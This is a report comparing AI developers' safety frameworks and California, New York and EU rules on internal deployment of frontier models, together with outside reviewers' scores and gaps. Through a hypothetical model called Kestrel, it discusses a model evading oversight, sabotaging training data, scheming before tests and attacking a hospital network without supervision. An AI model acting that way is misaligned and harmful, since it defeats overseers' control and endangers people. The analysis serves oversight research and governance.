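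The document sets one duty that internal use can trigger. For models under the EU Act, OpenAI will update its risk report "as appropriate" if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. One example it gives is when integrating a model into OpenAI's own systems materially increases risk. Giving Kestrel access to the training pipeline in June could qualify.

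Most of the rest describes current practice. OpenAI says it screens employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity, and by default runs models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections. California's duty to comply might make even these descriptions binding, because the law defines a framework as a company's "documented technical and organizational protocols". A court could reasonably decide that a company that stopped following a protocol had stopped complying, though OpenAI could avoid this by revising the document.

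Google appears to have written no separate document. frontierrisk tentatively welcomed this, since the author thought Anthropic and OpenAI had not needed to split their frameworks. Version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework is the obvious candidate for its framework under California's law, although Google does not say that the document serves that law. If it does, Google has been legally bound since April by its promise to approve the remaining risk before high-risk internal deployment, and by its much weaker position that baseline controls are enough to deal with misuse by staff.

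### One company, two texts

California law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. OpenAI uses similar figures in its Frontier Governance Framework.

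In its voluntary policy, Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves legal definitions to its compliance documents. Suppose Kestrel, running unsupervised, attacked a hospital network and 60 patients died. The risk of such an event would be catastrophic under California's definition, but probably not under Anthropic's voluntary policy.

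OpenAI's two documents also differ in which internal models they cover and for which risks. The Preparedness Framework requires tests of significant internal agents, including tests of their biological and chemical capabilities. The Frontier Governance Framework covers some internal models, and only for the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

If OpenAI built Kestrel, counted it as a significant agent and gave it to engineers without testing its knowledge of biology, it would break its voluntary Preparedness Framework. It would probably not break its Frontier Governance Framework, the binding document it has designated as its framework under California's law.

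OpenAI's binding document may even be too narrow to satisfy the statute. The statute covers risks from internal use "including" those of a model circumventing oversight, which suggests that other risks count too, such as an employee using an unfiltered model to make a weapon. OpenAI could reply that it deals with those risks in the Preparedness Framework, since it says that the two documents together describe its practices. But relying on the Preparedness Framework to satisfy the law would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the law does not bind it to that framework.

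Companies have respectable reasons for keeping two documents. Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to focus on the measures it considers most important, and OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. A company that faced a fine for every broken promise might also delete its most ambitious ones. But promises made only in the voluntary document depend on the company's goodwill, as they did before 2026.

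The law still forbids a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI would risk breaking the law if it announced that it had tested Kestrel's knowledge of biology when it hadn't. The state would find it harder to act if OpenAI skipped the tests and said nothing.

### The three gaps

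Kwon and Casper examined the European rules, the two state laws and a proposed federal law. They identified three gaps and concluded that internal systems could escape the intended oversight under all of them.

The laws do not make clear which internal uses they cover. In California and New York, this is mainly because the laws do not define "extensively". The companies' documents have not resolved the ambiguity. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not specify how much internal use is extensive, and Google's test depends on what staff do with a model.

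The laws rely on assessments at particular moments, but a company can change an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper describe a system that passes an assessment in January and then becomes much more capable by March through daily training and new tools. If the company judges each change too small to matter, it may report nothing until the next quarterly summary. The European rules address this better because they require updates when capabilities change materially, but the company still decides which changes are material.

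Regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do. An internal model lacks the outside users, researchers and journalists who notice problems in a public product. New York will learn from its register which companies to watch, but not what those companies are running. California and New York both receive summaries instead of the underlying test results, and neither state's law provides an independent way to check the summaries. California does protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report concerns, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

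The paper is an analysis of legal texts from January 2026, so it cannot show how regulators will use their powers. A demanding regulator might get more from a quarterly summary than the law requires. Charnock and colleagues have suggested that companies could include details such as how long models work without human direction and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Neither California's law nor the EU Code specifies these details.

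### Enforcement so far

The most prominent accusation under California's law is the Midas Project's disputed complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. It concerned a clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but in May OpenAI designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its legal text. Anyone making a similar complaint about a new model would therefore first have to show that the Preparedness Framework still binds the company.

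The public will have little official information for judging compliance. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The law does not require that report to cover the quarterly summaries on internal use, and it exempts those summaries from public records requests.

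## What have outside reviewers found missing?

Outside reviewers judge the frameworks mainly by reading them, because regulators publish so little about internal use. The reviewers broadly agree that developers define internal use loosely, set few deadlines and mostly check their own work. The most detailed scores come from *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They are weak evidence about internal use because none of the criteria covers what a developer requires before its staff use a model.

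| Reviewer | Date | Material | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | August 2024, March 2025, December 2025 | Published frameworks, twelve in the latest edition | Which elements do the frameworks share? |
| Stix and colleagues | April 2025 | More than twenty legal texts, and rules in other dangerous industries | How should companies and governments govern internal deployment? |
| Future of Life Institute | Summer and winter 2025 | Companies' survey answers | What do companies require before broad internal deployment? |
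| SaferAI | December 2025, revised in 2026 | Twelve frameworks, including Anthropic's version 2.2, OpenAI's version 2, Google's version 3.0 and Meta's first | How do the frameworks compare with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power? |
| Charnock and colleagues | 2026 | Earlier research and companies' safety reports | What should developers disclose about internal models? |

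### Missing rules for staff

Stix and colleagues made the broadest claim, writing that governance of the internal deployment of highly advanced systems "appears absent". This was too strong as a description of the frameworks, because Anthropic had required logs of all internal use in 2023 and Meta's first framework restricted dangerous models to small groups of staff. The claim is fairer if it means that these scattered clauses did not form a system.

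Outside reviewers looked for a model of oversight in industries whose products can do harm before anyone sells them, such as pesticides, new chemicals and biological toxins. Limits on access and use inside the organisation were common in these industries. The reviewers proposed that AI companies test for scheming before using a model internally, give staff different levels of access according to need, set up two bodies to supervise internal deployment, and prepare emergency plans with governments.

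Another proposal was to write a system card before internal deployment rather than at release. Kestrel's card would be due before the thirty researchers started work in May. It would go to cleared staff and relevant government agencies, so the public might still have to wait until September.

METR's list of nine common elements in the frameworks does not include internal use. The first edition of its report found capability thresholds in every policy it studied, but by December 2025 only nine of twelve frameworks had them. Developers have usually made their duties on internal use depend on a research-automation threshold, so a framework without thresholds has no obvious place for such a duty.

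The SaferAI criteria closest to internal use concern "assurance processes", which provide evidence that a model will not cause harm even if it has dangerous capabilities. Assurance processes were the weakest part of the developers' plans for reducing risk, with a median score of 6%. Anthropic had promised an affirmative case about misalignment without a plan for producing one. Google wrote that it was researching approaches for its highest level of deceptive ability. Eight of the twelve developers scored zero for defining what this evidence would have to show.

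SaferAI also found few independent checks. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators write.

### Missing information

Charnock and colleagues drew up fifteen questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance that a developer should answer about its internal models. They would start with four:

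- How do the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones?
- Which concerning behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond to them?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the most useful for detecting sabotage. An honest answer from Kestrel's developer would help readers estimate how likely it was that anyone had checked the training data Kestrel prepared in June. But the answer could embarrass a company that reviews very little, and Charnock and colleagues accept that it may belong in a private report to regulators.

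Charnock and colleagues also define internal deployment differently from earlier reviewers. They include any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. Stix and colleagues count a system as internally deployed only if it is available exclusively to its developer. By that definition, Kestrel would stop being internally deployed in September, even if engineers kept using it to build its successor.

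The newer definition fits the danger of sabotage better, because a public release does not reduce the damage a model can do inside the company. It is less suited to misuse by staff, because an employee could ask an unreleased model for help with a weapon without giving it any privileged task. Charnock and colleagues regard unreleased models as a related but separate subject, though they expect most such models to do privileged work.

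### From a clause to a percentage

OpenAI's halt clause shows how much of a SaferAI score depends on judgement. The clause requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. SaferAI's criterion on pausing has three parts. A developer should:

1. commit to pausing development or deployment until it has put sufficient safeguards in place
2. explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable
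3. explain how it would withdraw a model that is already in use.

SaferAI gave OpenAI 50%, which means OpenAI's framework addresses the criterion moderately but with important gaps. SaferAI credited the promise to halt but noted that OpenAI did not address withdrawal.

This criterion makes up 20% of a group of criteria. The group makes up 65% of one of SaferAI's four dimensions, and each dimension counts for a quarter of the total:

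20% × 65% × 25% = 3.25%

The 50% therefore contributes about 1.6 percentage points to OpenAI's total of 33%.

A stricter assessor could have given 25%, because OpenAI may resume once it has specified safeguards, but the criterion requires it to have implemented them. A more generous assessor could have given 75%, because OpenAI separately requires safeguards during development. A score of 75% would have raised OpenAI's total to about 34%, level with Anthropic's, the highest of the twelve.

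Other scores on the same criterion are also debatable. xAI received 50% for writing that it "may" shut a system down, although SaferAI generally marks down discretionary wording. Meta also received 50%, although SaferAI described it as the only company with both a clear commitment to halt and a clear process for deciding to do so. SaferAI had two further researchers review every score and published its reasons, so readers can see where they disagree with SaferAI.

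For internal use, the criterion's omissions matter more than the exact percentage. A company can pause a model's development while its staff keep using the finished version. A plan to withdraw the model is more relevant, but a company could earn credit for one that removed the model only from its customers.

### Why the reviewers reach different results

METR checks whether a framework contains a commitment, while SaferAI grades how strong the commitment is. METR found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks, including the seven that SaferAI scored zero for internal audit. METR also found provisions on when or how often models are tested in the OpenAI, Meta and Amazon frameworks, but SaferAI gave all three 0% for evaluation frequency, a criterion that rewards testing at regular intervals.

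That criterion could mislead a reader who cares about staff use. Anthropic scored 100% because its assessment schedule depended on both time and computing power, yet under that schedule thirty researchers could have used Kestrel throughout May before a new assessment was due. OpenAI scored 0%, though it has to test significant agents before deploying them internally. If Kestrel counted as such an agent, OpenAI's rule would have protected against untested internal use better than Anthropic's.

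The scores can also fall when a company improves its rules on internal use. SaferAI lists five changes in version 3.0 of Google's framework that lowered its scores. Two of them affect the review of models that automate research. Google replaced its example of substantial acceleration, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, with a reference to "historical rates". It also changed "will" to "may" in its commitment to update its safety cases. Both changes weaken the framework, but version 3.0 also introduced Google's first review before large-scale internal deployment, which does not appear in SaferAI's list of changes.

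Scorecards with a wider scope than SaferAI's rank companies differently. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google 20%, while AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's scorecard, gave Meta 5% and Google 20%. The Future of Life Institute also rates Google above Meta. SaferAI attributes the difference to its focus on written commitments, since the others also consider things like safety research and the reports companies publish about their models.

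The Institute's survey comes closest to evidence of what companies do internally, because the Institute asked them directly about testing, logs and access. But the survey's findings on timing are based on three answers that nobody outside the companies checked.

### Which gaps have closed?

SaferAI finished its assessment before the rewrites of 2026. The table compares the reviewers' main findings with later changes.

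| Gap | Who identified it | What has changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests for scheming before internal use | Stix and colleagues | Google must assess misalignment risk once a model reaches its stealth threshold. OpenAI describes alignment tests in a post, outside its framework. | Partly closed |
| No levels of staff access | Stix and colleagues | Meta removed its limits on access. Anthropic recommends a Usage Policy for staff but does not commit to one. | Widened at Meta, otherwise largely open |
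| Unclear which internal uses count | Kwon and Casper, writing about laws | Google defined "high-risk" internal deployment and Meta defined internal deployment. OpenAI has not defined "large-scale". | Partly closed |
| No regular testing at most companies | SaferAI | Anthropic no longer sets a deadline for testing an internal model. Meta now rates models separately for internal deployment. | Widened at Anthropic, partly closed at Meta |
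| No plan for producing evidence that a model is safe | SaferAI | Anthropic replaced its promised affirmative case with Risk Reports and a recommendation to the industry. Google removed its highest level of deceptive ability. | Widened |
| No promise of independent publication by evaluators | SaferAI | Anthropic asks outside reviewers to publish their findings, but requires a review only in narrow circumstances. | Partly closed at Anthropic |
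| Little public information about internal models | Charnock and colleagues | Anthropic disclosed two unreleased models in August 2026. Google described its engineers' use of AI in its report on Argon. | Partly closed |

Some clauses that earned high marks are no longer in the frameworks. SaferAI gave Meta 75% for matching its security to the level of risk, and quoted the rule that only a few experts could access a Critical model. Meta dropped that rule in April 2026.

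SaferAI gave OpenAI 50%, the highest score for defining what assurance processes must achieve, because of its five claims about misaligned models. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI narrowed the conditions under which it has to make those claims, without changing the wording. SaferAI's criterion does not measure when the claims are required.

### Would precise promises go out of date?

Anthropic has given the fullest reply to demands for precision. Its specific testing methods became outdated as research progressed, and Karnofsky argued that some of its old requirements had distorted its safety work. Cohere makes a related argument for leaving autonomous AI out of its framework, because it considers studies of the danger "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". SaferAI replied that Cohere does not explain what evidence would change its mind.

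SaferAI accepts that flexibility may be appropriate in a framework meant to help a company learn. It thinks flexibility is a greater problem when regulators and the public want to use the framework to hold the company to its commitments, and new laws increasingly assume that frameworks can be used this way.

SaferAI's results suggest where the developers' argument is strongest. SaferAI calculated the score of a hypothetical framework that combined the best provision any of the twelve developers had written for each criterion. It would score 54% overall, three times the median. It would score 75% on governance, where the median is 20%, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, where the median is 17%.

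Even the best published risk analysis is poor, which fits the claim that the science is immature. The gap in governance is harder to excuse. G42 has a management committee for AI risk, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and the boards of OpenAI and Naver have a defined role in overseeing risk. Most developers have adopted none of these arrangements.

Many of the missing details about staff use are of this second kind. A company can name the person who approves internal deployment, and require the decision before any employee uses the model, without a better test for scheming. It would need a better test to set a reliable threshold for when a model can evade monitoring, so some flexibility there makes sense.

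The provisions that scored better in this comparison may not be practical. Companies outside the five leading developers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, hold the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. SaferAI notes that these companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

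### What a missing promise shows about conduct

A developer may take precautions that its framework does not mention. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before deploying it widely inside the company. Anthropic's policy did not require this test, so the test would not have earned a point in a review of the policy's text. The company could also abandon the test more easily, since it would have no published rule to change.

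Developers can fail to follow even a well-written framework, but a framework's wording often makes a failure hard to establish. SaferAI cites xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. But xAI's draft framework applied only to future models "not currently in development", so whether xAI broke its commitment may depend on when it began developing Grok 4. In August, the next version of the framework dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4's results on cyber tests had exceeded.

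SaferAI also warns that its criteria measure whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. A developer could score well for having thresholds but set them so high that no dangerous model would reach them. The scores still help show which promises an outsider could check, but a difference of a few points between two companies doesn't show which is the safer place for staff to run a powerful model.

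Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, because a false statement leaves a written record, but they admit that outsiders without access to the models could struggle to discover that it was false. They also report that in early 2026 METR carried out the first assessment of this risk to cover more than one company, examining the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A reviewer with that kind of access can test a company's account of its models, which isn't possible by reading its framework.
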